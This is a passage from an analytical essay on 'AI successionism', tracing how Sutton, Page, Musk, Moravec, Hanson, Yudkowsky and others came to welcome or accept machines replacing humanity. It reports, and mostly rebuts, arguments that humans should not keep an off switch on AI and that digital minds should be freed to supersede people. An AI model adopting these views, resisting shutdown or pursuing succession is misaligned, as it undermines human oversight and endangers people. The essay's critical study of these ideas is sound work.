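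Sutton then said he was open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel asked what kind of change, since the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian who was sick of the tsar would still have wanted to know what was coming before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wishes, because other people will want something else and that will cause conflict. He thought people would do better to focus on their families and their own goals, which they can control.

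This is sensible advice for someone tempted to plan the next thousand years. It is much less convincing as advice about superintelligence, because whoever builds it is also pushing the future in a direction that others do not want. If it is aggressive for one group to stop the machines on everybody's behalf, building them on everybody's behalf seems aggressive too.

Sutton came close to this problem near the end of the interview. Patel had suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton allowed that this was reasonable, and added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. But the first step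 of his argument is that people will never agree on how the world should go, so many will object to succession. If it comes anyway, it will not be voluntary for them. Moravec would have answered that each customer freely chooses to buy a robot, but neighbours who buy none will still have to live in the future that those purchases bring about.

Earlier in the conversation, Sutton had described a danger that he expects AIs to face. An AI could send out copies of itself to learn about different things and then absorb what they learned. He said it would have to be careful, because the new material might contain viruses or hidden goals that could destroy it, and "you can lose your mind this way". Sutton takes this danger seriously for digital minds, and people who worry about handing their institutions over to AI fear much the same thing.

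Opening a conference in Shanghai earlier that September, he said that fear of AI was exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). Some organisations do raise money by warning about AI, but far more goes to those who build it, so pointing to who benefits does not strengthen his case.

### The child and the off switch

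Sutton's best-known comparison comes from an essay that the author David A. Price published in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025. Price had thought of AI people as either optimists, who expected no trouble in aligning AI with human interests, or "doomers", who wanted to stop its development before it killed everyone. Then a repost on X led him to Sutton, who had asked why AIs should not be powerful if they became smarter than people. Price called people with this view the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", and the essay spread widely through summaries such as Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

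Sutton told Price that AIs, unlike other inventions, are like children. He asked whether a parent would want "a button" to turn off a child that did the wrong thing, and complained that people simply assume they should be able to control AIs.

Nobody wants an off switch for a child, but parents have other safeguards. A child is weak and dependent for many years, is born with roughly the same feelings as other people, and grows up among millions of others who are about as strong. If it becomes a murderer, the police can usually stop it. Engineers want an off switch for AI because they may have none of these safeguards. The comparison with a child works better as an argument about how to treat a machine that has feelings. Killing such a machine for disobeying would be a serious matter, and for the same reason, so would making a million copies of it and selling their labour.

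Price also asked whether Sutton would be at peace if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually, which is close to what Moravec recalled thinking when Weizenbaum accused him of discussing genocide. Sutton added that humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be. If we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". People who quote him tend to drop that condition, though it is a large one. He did not say that we are holding the universe back, or how anyone could find out. Even if we were, someone could agree that a universe without us might be better overall and still think it wrong for anyone to kill us to get there.

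In the extracts reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price finds two value judgements under the talk of substrates and evolution: a distaste for the human body, which he says these people see as a slow and fragile vessel, and a version of "might makes right". Sutton's phrase "meat humans" and Minsky's remark that the brain is a computer made out of meat fit the first. But Sutton also told Patel that what humans share with other animals is more interesting than what sets them apart, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, which hardly suggests contempt for the body. In his fourth step, Sutton predicts that the intelligent will get power but doesn't say that they deserve it. He came much closer to "might makes right" when he asked his followers on X why the smarter party shouldn't be the more powerful one.

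Landymore objects that these people treat humanity as expendable while giving it a vital cosmic role as a stepping stone. That is not really a contradiction, because a stepping stone can be essential and still be left behind. The problem is thinking of people as stepping stones, when each person's life matters to them whether or not it leads to anything else.

Price called the position niche, with influential believers. He got that impression partly from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft but does not speak for it. Without naming anyone, Lanier said that the idea regularly came up at AI researchers' dinners and parties, and that the few who believed it were "positioned in stations of great influence".

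### Why Sutton does not build today's models

Landymore points out that Sutton neither runs a big technology company nor designs its models, and that he thinks most of the industry is on the wrong track. In the heading of his interview, Patel has Sutton calling large language models "a dead end", but the phrase is Patel's. In the interview, Sutton argued more specifically that language models learn to do what a person would do, whereas an animal learns from what happens when it acts. In his view, the models have no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. When Patel pointed out that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics consists of working out consequences from assumptions, while anyone who wants to know about the physical world has to learn about it. He expected systems that learn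 from experience to overtake language models eventually.

In a 2025 keynote, Sutton presented his own design, the OaK architecture, and said that superintelligent agents were coming and would be good for the world, according to a summary by the blogger galtay. By 2026 he granted that language models were roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also called catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". In 2026 he founded Oak Lab. He and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion adjustable connections that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

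Sutton, one of the most eminent people in AI, welcomes succession but has built none of the systems that have made others worry about it, although companies now train those systems with reinforcement learning, his field. His scepticism about them also complicates his talk of AI as our offspring. A language model learns from what people have written, much as Moravec thought robots would inherit human culture. The machines Sutton prefers would learn mostly from their own experience, and so would inherit less from us.

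### Larry Page and the birthday party

Unlike Sutton, Larry Page was running a leading AI company when he reportedly endorsed succession. Everything known about what he said comes from other people, mainly two of them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, heard Larry Page argue with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015 and described the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark remembers Page making a passionate case that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page said it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that people should free them and let the best minds win. Slashdot's extracts misdate the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.

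Musk, the other witness, has told the story many times, including in the first episode of a Tablet magazine podcast, released on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese. He says that in those years he stayed at Page's house once or twice a month, and that they discussed the future of AI dozens or even hundreds of times. At the party, in the Napa Valley, Musk told Page that they had to make sure humans still existed in future and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk describes this as the last straw. He says that Google then had most of the world's best AI researchers, computing power and money, and that Page did not seem to care whether humanity survived, so he decided to start OpenAI as a counterweight.

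Musk is not a neutral witness, since the story makes him the defender of humanity and explains why he started one of Google's rivals. Tegmark had less reason to embellish it, and his version supports the main point, that Page welcomed succession and did not merely expect it. Neither reports that Page hoped anyone would die. Jacobin adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense", which would put him at the far end of the scale, but this is also hearsay. If the reports are right, Page welcomed succession and, as head of Google, paid for a good deal of the work towards it.

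His argument, as reported, is weaker than Sutton's. "Let the best minds win" depends on what "best" means. If the best minds are simply the ones that win, the slogan is empty. If they are the wisest or the kindest, nothing guarantees that they will win, so the slogan gives no reason to leave AI unrestrained. The charge of speciesism is also mistaken. Philosophers such as Peter Singer use the word for giving an animal's pain less weight because the animal isn't human. Musk, by his own account, had asked only that humans go on existing, and a person can want that while caring just as much about a conscious machine. Minsky had made the same mistake with Horgan.

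### Jürgen Schmidhuber and Guillaume Verdon

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped invent a type of neural network that companies later used for speech recognition and translation, finds it "okay" that humans will not remain the crown of creation. He expects the cleverest machines to lose interest in humans and leave for space, where most of the energy and raw material is. He accepts this prospect with some admiration, and he has spent his career trying to build such machines.

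Guillaume Verdon is harder to classify. He is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before founding the chip company Extropic. He led the effective accelerationism movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. In 2022 he and another pseudonymous writer posted the movement's principles. They argued from thermodynamics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up more energy. Living things do this, they reasoned, and intelligent civilisations do it better, so people should go along with the tendency and speed it up. They said they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence.

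Verdon's argument repeats Sutton's "in which case", with physics in place of the development of the universe. A forest fire uses up energy much faster than a growing forest does, but nobody thinks this is a reason to light one. Verdon could reply that over centuries the forest, or the civilisation that looks after it, will use more. His argument would then rest on valuing the growth of civilisation, as many people do, rather than on thermodynamics.

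Verdon's principles do not require anyone to want humans replaced. But someone who has no preference between human and machine carriers of intelligence has given up the main reason other people have for stopping the machines. Of the four attitudes, Verdon certainly has acceptance, and he works for faster progress in AI. Whether to count him as welcoming a world without humans depends on how far one believes the movement's denials.

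### Musk and the bootloader

Musk quarrelled with Page over succession, and by October 2026 journalists were asking whether he had come round to it. On 3 August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. On 2 April 2025 he repeated the forecast to a much larger following, without the hope or the "unfortunately". Arena's *The Silicon Man* gives both posts.

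In early October 2026 Musk posted again about humanity as a bootloader. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader* (5 October 2026), he now suggested that filling this role could count as success for humanity, with superintelligence spreading beyond the Earth. In IBTimes UK's view he had recast his old warning, though he still stressed the risks of AI.

Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* had already read Musk's 2025 post as all but saying that the point of humanity is to bring about a superintelligence that will supplant it. That was unfair, because Musk had said only how things increasingly appeared, not what humanity was for. The 2026 post makes the reading more reasonable, because "success" is a value judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on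 an interview from earlier that year, also took Musk to be content with a future of conscious, intelligent AIs and less concerned about whether humans survived. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk had said in July 2025 that he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly for humanity. That remark shows curiosity, which is compatible with thinking the outcome would be a disaster.

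In December, Tablet's interviewer asked Musk whether being a bootloader was a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk said he expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, so that even trillions of people could not keep up. To a superintelligence, he said, the wars and alliances of nations will look like the behavior of chimpanzee tribes. But he thinks humans should stay on as a safety backstop, because they have proved hardy on Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. Ifeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), another Chinese account of the interview, describes his refusal to reduce humanity to a bootloader as based on engineering rather than sentiment.

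Musk's bootloader metaphor fits this reading better than his critics acknowledge. A computer keeps its bootloader after starting up because it will need it again if the system crashes. But a backup is useful only while the main system might fail. If digital minds proved perfectly reliable, Musk's engineering argument for keeping people would no longer hold.

In the same interview he sides with humanity, and suggests that AI's goal could be to maximise the freedom of action of all humanity, an idea he heard years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. He attacks people who think the Earth would be better with nobody on it, and says they should start with themselves. His favourite future is the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines run nearly everything that matters and act as friendly guardians who help people flourish.

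In a world like that, succession has happened without extinction. Musk still disagrees with Page about whether humans must survive, and the disagreement is serious if the reports about Page are accurate. They are much closer on who should be in charge. In the 2014 post Musk regretted the prospect of succession, and by December 2026 he was describing a pleasant version of it as the best outcome he knew of.

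## Whether the later views came from the earlier ones

Much of what Sutton, Page and Musk have said about succession resembles what Moravec said thirty years earlier. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, argues that this is no coincidence. He starts with a 1987 line in which Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Wright says this vision caught on in Silicon Valley, where transhumanism became almost a religion among the industry's most powerful people. Transhumanism is the belief that technology will free people from biological limits, including death.

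But Wright names nobody who got the idea from Moravec, and two of his main examples don't believe it. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a columnist asked him whether the human race should survive, but then said yes. Marc Andreessen, another investor, published a manifesto in 2023 in which humanity masters its technology and civilises the cosmos, which is nearly the opposite of succession.

To show that the later views came from the earlier ones, we need evidence of how the ideas were passed on. Someone who quotes Moravec has come across his ideas. Someone who went to the same conferences had the chance to learn from him, but may have gone because they already agreed with him. Two people with similar views may both have got them from Darwin or science fiction.

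### What Sutton took from Moravec

Sutton's slides *Creating Human-level AI* twice show a chart of the growth in computing power, which he credits to "Hans Moravec, 1998". The chart probably comes from Moravec's paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. On another slide, Sutton estimates a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never comes.

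Sutton's slides are undated, but they include a projection that a computer would become world champion at the board game Go in 2025. He must have made them before March 2016, when a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of a podcast, lists him among those at the 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, has the slides on its website. Sutton was therefore using Moravec's work about eight years before his remarks on succession drew wide attention.

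Both men also made the same argument about computing. Moravec argued in his paper that AI programs improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In his slides, Sutton says that researchers in chess, Go, language and vision first thought that human ideas were the key, but large amounts of search or data turned out to matter more. He made the same case in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton had watched much of this happen and could have drawn the lesson himself, but he clearly knew Moravec's figures.

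Sutton seems to have drawn on Moravec for more than ideas about computing. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence". Journalists quote the words as his own, but they appear to be Moravec's. In the opening chapter of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the machines could do this rather quickly, and that he was less alarmed than many people because he considered them "our progeny, 'mind children' built in our image and likeness". Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, puts the remark about progeny beside Sutton's remark that we guide and teach our children but they "grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different.

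If Sutton was quoting Moravec, he is the clearest case of a prominent figure of the 2020s taking words about succession itself from one of the three earlier researchers. Even so, Moravec may not have persuaded him, since people often quote writers they already agree with. Only the chart in the slides of about 2015 comes from Moravec, and Sutton's case for sharing power with machines differs from Moravec's. Sutton defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion, a definition that would exclude Moravec's contented robots. He argues that slavery always makes enemies, so superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He tells his audience to "lose your sense of entitlement" and to include AIs in their circle of empathy.

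Moravec and Sutton also describe the history of life differently. Moravec's turning point comes when culture no longer needs genes. In his slides, Sutton places it between an "Age of Replicators" and an "Age of Design", when designed things become more prominent than things that copy themselves. Sutton could have reached that view without reading *Mind Children*.

### The Extropians and their mailing lists

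In April 1994 Moravec contributed a paper to the first conference of the Extropy Institute, a group of transhumanists who wanted indefinitely long lives and unlimited growth. Its leader, the philosopher Max More, edited the proceedings. Moravec's paper had the same title, *The Age of Robots*, as the 1993 paper in which he described the long retirement and the rogue companies in space. If the text was also the same, people who wanted to live indefinitely were reading a forecast that most original-model humans would eventually disappear.

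Before they became prominent in arguments about AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, used early mailing lists to discuss questions that Moravec had raised, according to Huxiu. They asked whether a machine could repeatedly improve itself, how fast that would go, and whether people could speed it up.

There is direct evidence that Hanson read Moravec closely. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson complained that Moravec's paper on computer hardware read like a chapter of a popular book and did not answer obvious objections. But he also wrote that it had made him "seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales". The word "hopeful" suggests that he wanted AI to come sooner. In the 2020s the host of an Info-Tech podcast introduced Hanson as someone who thinks AI will inevitably replace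 humans, "almost certainly as a species". This is the host's summary, and it describes a forecast, not a welcome. Still, Hanson apparently came to share Moravec's expectation that machines would succeed humans.

Yudkowsky went further than either of them, but later changed his mind. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* quotes him declaring in 1998, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity is the moment when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether it would upgrade us or take us apart for spare atoms, but said that if it came down to "Us or Them" he was with Them. Unlike Moravec, he did not offer the comfort that the machines would be our children.

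Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to help bring about the Singularity. He later concluded that a superintelligence would by default kill everyone unless its makers aligned it with human values, and he has warned of this ever since. He and his co-author Nate Soares now want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research. They haven't given up all of the older vision, though. Konstantinou cites the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who points out that they still think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps built by our more intelligent descendants.

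Yudkowsky also played a part in DeepMind's early history. Shane Legg, one of its founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing him speak. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky organised, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel invested $2.25 million and became the company's first major investor. Google later bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, and Sutton joined it in 2017. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once joked that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up human-level AI than anyone else.

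The links from the Extropians through DeepMind to Sutton are mostly introductions and money. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence by 2010, so any opinion he passed on through those links was more likely to be fear than welcome. When Sutton called for accepting succession in July 2023, he had spent several years at DeepMind, which owed its first big investment partly to Yudkowsky, who had once held that view and rejected it.

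Konstantinou also reports a broader claim about where these views came from. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, Extropianism, Cosmism, effective altruism and several other movements into what they call the TESCREAL bundle, after the movements' initials. They trace them all to a belief in a hierarchy of human intelligence, inherited from eugenics, and to an eager expectation that humanity will be transformed or overcome. The mailing lists do show an overlap in people. But the bundle contains both Yudkowsky, who wants frontier research banned, and people who want it to go faster, so belonging to it can't explain why some of them welcome succession.

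### Kurzweil and Goertzel

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, studied under Minsky at MIT and regarded him as a mentor. He joined Google in 2012 after Page recruited him. Huxiu says that his charts of accelerating progress owe a great deal to Moravec. Kurzweil's website carries a copy of *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec's (2000) article about building robot minds in the order in which animal minds evolved.

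Page could therefore have heard Minsky's and Moravec's ideas from Kurzweil, his employee. But Kurzweil mainly advocates merging humans with machines, while Page, as Tegmark and Musk remember him, talked about freeing digital minds and letting the best ones win. Page had also been interested in AI long before he hired Kurzweil. Neither Tegmark nor Musk says where Page got his view, so Kurzweil is only a possible source.

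De Garis found an audience among researchers who were trying to build machines with general intelligence. His 2008 paper appeared at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to start the series, co-edited the proceedings. The two men then worked together on artificial brains and published a joint survey of such projects in 2010. Of the contacts described here, theirs comes closest to a working partnership. Goertzel also published *A Cosmist Manifesto* that year. The word "cosmist" may not have come from de Garis, who also used it, because Goertzel knew the work of the Russian cosmists, who had hoped to settle space and raise the dead around 1900. Goertzel hopes for a good outcome for humans as well as machines, and he did not adopt de Garis's prophecy of war.

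De Garis's ideas do not seem to have reached the mainstream from there. His paper for the 2008 conference cites only his own book, and ends by referring readers to a BBC programme in which he was the pessimist and Kurzweil the optimist. In his slides, Sutton called research on artificial general intelligence "a sort of outsider AI", done outside the normal channels of publication. He admired its ambition and thought mainstream AI had lost sight of such aims, but he said its ideas had been vetted less rigorously and had affected public perceptions more than science.

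### The same words

In 1994 Moravec described the end state in two ways, one of which was "a worthy successor". Thirty years later Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews AI researchers, used the phrase as the name of a project. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes a meeting about an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it.

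Moravec used "worthy successor" to describe what would exist at the end of the process, whereas Faggella uses it for a standard that a machine should meet before anyone hands over to it. People also use the phrase for a new headmaster or football manager, so two writers could easily arrive at it independently. Writers could just as easily arrive independently at comparing humans to apes, which has been a familiar way to belittle humanity since Darwin. Minsky called humans "dressed up chimpanzees", and Kulveit quotes Faggella as saying that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth.

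Minsky's accusation that Horgan was racist also resembles Page's accusation that Musk was speciesist. But philosophers had been using "speciesism" about animals since the 1970s, and Page could have extended the word to machines without knowing about Minsky's conversation. Kulveit offers a better explanation of why both men made this accusation. Many people in the West grew up with civil-rights activists as their heroes, so an argument that treats loyalty to humans as bigotry easily appeals to them.

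Sutton and Minsky also both talked about backing people up. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, Sutton says that people might one day be digitised, and that "you don't have to die if you can have a backup". He asks whether the restored person would be the same one, and points out that somebody could restore the backup a thousand times. Minsky had told Horgan that with a backup he could try dangerous things. Anyone familiar with computer backups could probably think of backing up a person without Minsky's help.

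### Kulveit's explanation

These similarities fit the idea that people independently come to welcome human obsolescence whenever they start building thinking machines. Quillian held this view in 1970, before *Mind Children* was published. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has proposed an explanation for why such a view might keep recurring and spread.

He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument that it is dangerous, because people would probably not stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The strain also comes from sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, a wish to be on the winning side, and long experience of technology usually making life better. An idea that relieves the strain will tend to spread,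 whether or not it is true. It has to let the builders believe that their work makes them heroes, that history is on their side, and that the future will be good.

Succession meets all of these conditions. If the machines are our children, the person who builds them is a kind of parent. If their rise is inevitable, resisting it is futile. If they are better than us, replacing us is an improvement. Kulveit thinks this is one of the less common ways for builders to justify their work. They can also tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build the machines first, that they must stay close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is small.

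A reader who commented on the essay objected that somebody could write much the same about AI safety, and that it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit accepted that he could have used several examples, and said he had similar concerns about how predictions of doom spread. He had said at the start that he was not judging whether the ideas were true, though he believes they are false and dangerous. Sutton told his audience in Shanghai that some organisations benefit from the fear of AI, and Kulveit suggests that some AI builders benefit from welcoming it. Even if both are right, we still would not know whether succession was good.

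Kulveit adds that machines can now spread the idea themselves. A chatbot character that persuades users it is conscious can win attention and resources, which help it multiply. AI companies, by contrast, train their assistants to seem harmless. He thinks the assistants end up with a mild version of the idea, in which succession is possible in theory and humans and AIs are partners. If Kulveit is right, some people in the 2020s may get the idea from a language model that learned it from text about Moravec, even if neither the person nor the model mentions him.

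### How to tell the explanations apart

Kulveit's account is consistent with the later views having come from the earlier ones. He says that cultures rarely come up with new ideas and usually recombine old ones, and he lists Moravec's "mind children" among the raw materials. Moravec could have supplied the idea while the discomfort of AI researchers made it popular. The alternative to the later views having come from Moravec is that people in the 2020s would have said the same things if he had never written.

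Shared peculiar details are better evidence of borrowing than shared general ideas, which writers can reach independently. Moravec's writings are full of such details, including police clauses for robot companies, a pension from birth, and converted humans who give up their vote for a severance payment. If the later enthusiasts had built their views on his, some of these details should turn up in what they say. What they share with him is mostly general, such as the comparison with children, evolution as a story of progress, and the claim that nobody can stop it. Sutton's phrase about displacement is an exception, since its wording is unusual enough to point to a source.

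Kulveit's account leads to a different prediction. He says the strain grows as human-level AI approaches and is worse for people socially close to its development. Someone could test this by asking researchers about succession when they join a frontier lab and again a few years later, and asking equally well-informed people elsewhere the same questions. If the lab's researchers came to favour succession and the others didn't, that would support him. If they already favoured it when they arrived, the labs would merely be attracting people who think that way.

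Kulveit's prediction fits the known cases poorly. Moravec welcomed the machines when he thought they were forty years away. Yudkowsky embraced the Singularity as a teenager with no lab, and changed sides when he took the danger more seriously. Sutton doesn't build the systems that alarm people. De Garis felt the strain as badly as anyone and sided with the Cosmists, but he still couldn't sleep. Page, who ran a company that was investing heavily in AI, fits best, though his views are known only second-hand. But these are a few famous people, and Kulveit was writing about how an idea spreads through a large group. He also allows builders so many other excuses that a lab with no successionists would not refute him. To make the theory testable, he would have to say which builders will choose succession and which will choose another excuse.

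### Who was influential

De Garis had the least influence of the three, although he was the first to work out what a public quarrel over succession might look like. He invented a vocabulary for that quarrel, but hardly anyone used it when the quarrel came. People who oppose succession don't call themselves Terrans, his term for them. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with naming "successionism" and treats the debate as recent. De Garis's 2008 paper had already described humanity's destiny as a "stepping stone" to a higher form of being, the image that Landymore criticised in 2025.

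Minsky greatly influenced the field as a founder and teacher, but his influence on later views of human obsolescence is harder to find. The part of his vision that lasted was the idea of humans becoming machines, which Kurzweil made famous and Musk also believes in. Many later views resemble Minsky's hope for designed minds smarter than us, but nobody in the 2020s group is known to have taken it from him.

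Moravec had the most influence, although he gave up writing and lecturing a few years after *Robot* because he was tired of travelling around trying to convince people, and concentrated on Seegrid, his industrial robot company. Gwern says that until recently hardly anyone believed his forecasts. Those who took them seriously included Hanson, Kurzweil and Sutton, and Huxiu credits the circle around the early mailing lists with passing the expectation of superintelligence on to Silicon Valley, Altman and Musk. Far more people came to share that expectation than his pleasure in it. Yudkowsky's alarm and Sutton's pride both start from the belief that machines will overtake us, and Moravec did as much as anyone to predict when that would happen.

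## Whether the machines would be our descendants

Moravec was cheerful about the end of humanity because he thought the robots would be our children. Most people who have welcomed succession since then have said something similar, and their welcome depends on this claim more than on any forecast. Every generation leaves the world to its children, but it would be a terrible mistake to leave it to strangers we had wrongly taken for our children.

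The people who call machines our heirs rely on five different grounds, and a machine could meet one of them and fail the others.

| Ground | Who relies on it | What the machines would get from us |
|---|---|---|
| They carry our culture | Moravec | Skills, knowledge and goals |
| They contain uploaded people | Moravec, Hanson | Whole minds |
| They are ourselves, rebuilt | Minsky, Altman | Memories and habits, kept while the parts change |
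| We designed them | Sutton | Their construction |
| They learned from human writing | Hanson | Our ways of talking, and perhaps our values |
| None | De Garis | Existence, and possibly nothing else |

De Garis is the exception, because he thought an artilect might feel nothing for its makers. He wanted artilects because they would be magnificent, a reason that does not depend on any kinship with us. The others want us to be glad about the machines as parents are about their children.

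### Why parents are glad

Parents are usually glad of a child for several reasons. The child resembles them, they love it, and it generally comes to love them. It grows up sharing much of what they value, it is conscious and so can enjoy its life, and its parents normally live to see this. Parents can still be glad when one of these reasons is missing. An adopted child may not look like anyone in the family, and a mother who dies in childbirth may still have wanted the child to live. But if all of these reasons were missing, a parent would have no reason to be glad, even if we still called the child theirs.

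Robin Hanson makes the most literal claim of descent. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he treats "descendants" as a technical term in Darwinian theory. Anything that causes later things to resemble it, and to have a similar tendency themselves, has descendants. DNA and culture are both special cases. Hanson accepts that if you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles the same way, those are technically your descendants, though not valuable ones, since they share few of your features and friction soon stops them.

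As the pebbles show, little follows from the word "descendant" alone, so Hanson adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs qualify. They may well inherit a lot and spread widely, but a superintelligence would hardly need our support, and its opponents worry that it would harm our human descendants. One reader replied that people rarely care about descendants simply as descendants, but are attached to particular people, and to humanity because of what humans have in common.

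Hanson also argues from evolution in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He writes that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, however strange, so fighting ours would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". But people who use contraception make the same sort of mistake, and few of them worry about it. Hanson compares opponents of AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day kill everyone who stayed behind. Nobody lives in space yet, he says, so there are no rivals to fear, only different kinds of descendants. He allows that the fear might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. But most parents who worry about AI think they are in that position, since their children will not be machines.

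The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a factual disagreement beneath this dispute. In his reconstruction, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Hanson's opponents fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards our own group. His charge fails if either claim is true. Even if AIs descend from us through culture, both claims could still be true, because the people who have overthrown governments inherited human culture too.

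### Heirs to a culture

Moravec's machines would please a parent only if they went on valuing the culture they carried, and he gave reasons to doubt that they would. In a passage from *Mind Children* that The New Atlantis reproduces, he warns that even people who had moved into machines, who would start out with more of us in them than any robot, would have to "die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors. Their present memories and interests would at best end up in "a dusty archive".

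Charles Rubin argues in his New Atlantis essay that little of humanity might last in the machines. Humans keep traces of their ancestors because evolution builds new parts on top of old ones, but machines that redesign themselves will choose what to keep. People who argue that human nature is badly designed can't expect the machines to keep much of it.

Hanson's more recent reason for hope is that we are giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy, because we want them to live and work with us. He argues that they will tend to pass these on when they help to build better AIs. Today's language models certainly learn to express these things, because they learn from human writing, but that doesn't show that they value them. A model might only imitate the values in that writing, in which case its words would not tell us how it would treat us.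 It might also come to hold them. To count language models as heirs, we need to know which of these their training produces.

Some people have a more modest hope. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes speakers who think AI could carry human legacy beyond the Earth. One argument is that AI-led missions could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, so that something of humanity would remain even if the people on Earth died out. Most of us would be glad of that, but the capsule would still need someone to find and open it.

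### Uploaded and rebuilt people

Moravec's hopes for uploading rest on his view that a person is a pattern, so that preserving the pattern preserves the person. He called the rest "jelly." *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) concludes instead that the upload would not be you. An uploaded mind could be copied, which raises the same problem as it did for Minsky's test of identity. Torres also quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

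This is a serious objection to uploading as a way of surviving, but it doesn't show that the upload would be a bad heir, since children aren't their parents either. A conscious upload that remembered a woman's childhood and loved her friends would resemble her more closely than any daughter could. She might reasonably be glad to leave it behind, as long as the procedure did not kill her while she still wanted to live. Torres also doubts that an upload would be conscious.

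Uploading a person is easy to confuse with producing a descendant. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told the guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation of humans who would need to think about procreating biologically, and that they could upload their consciousness instead. But an uploaded guest would be at most the same person, so if everyone took the host's advice, the present generation would continue forever and there would be no next one.

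Hanson wrote a book about a society of uploads, whom he calls "ems". He told readers who saw no point in envisioning the lives of their descendants that they had best quit. An economist reviewing the book at Econlib in 2016 complained that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as you or me, and says "vanishingly little" about biological people in the age of the ems.

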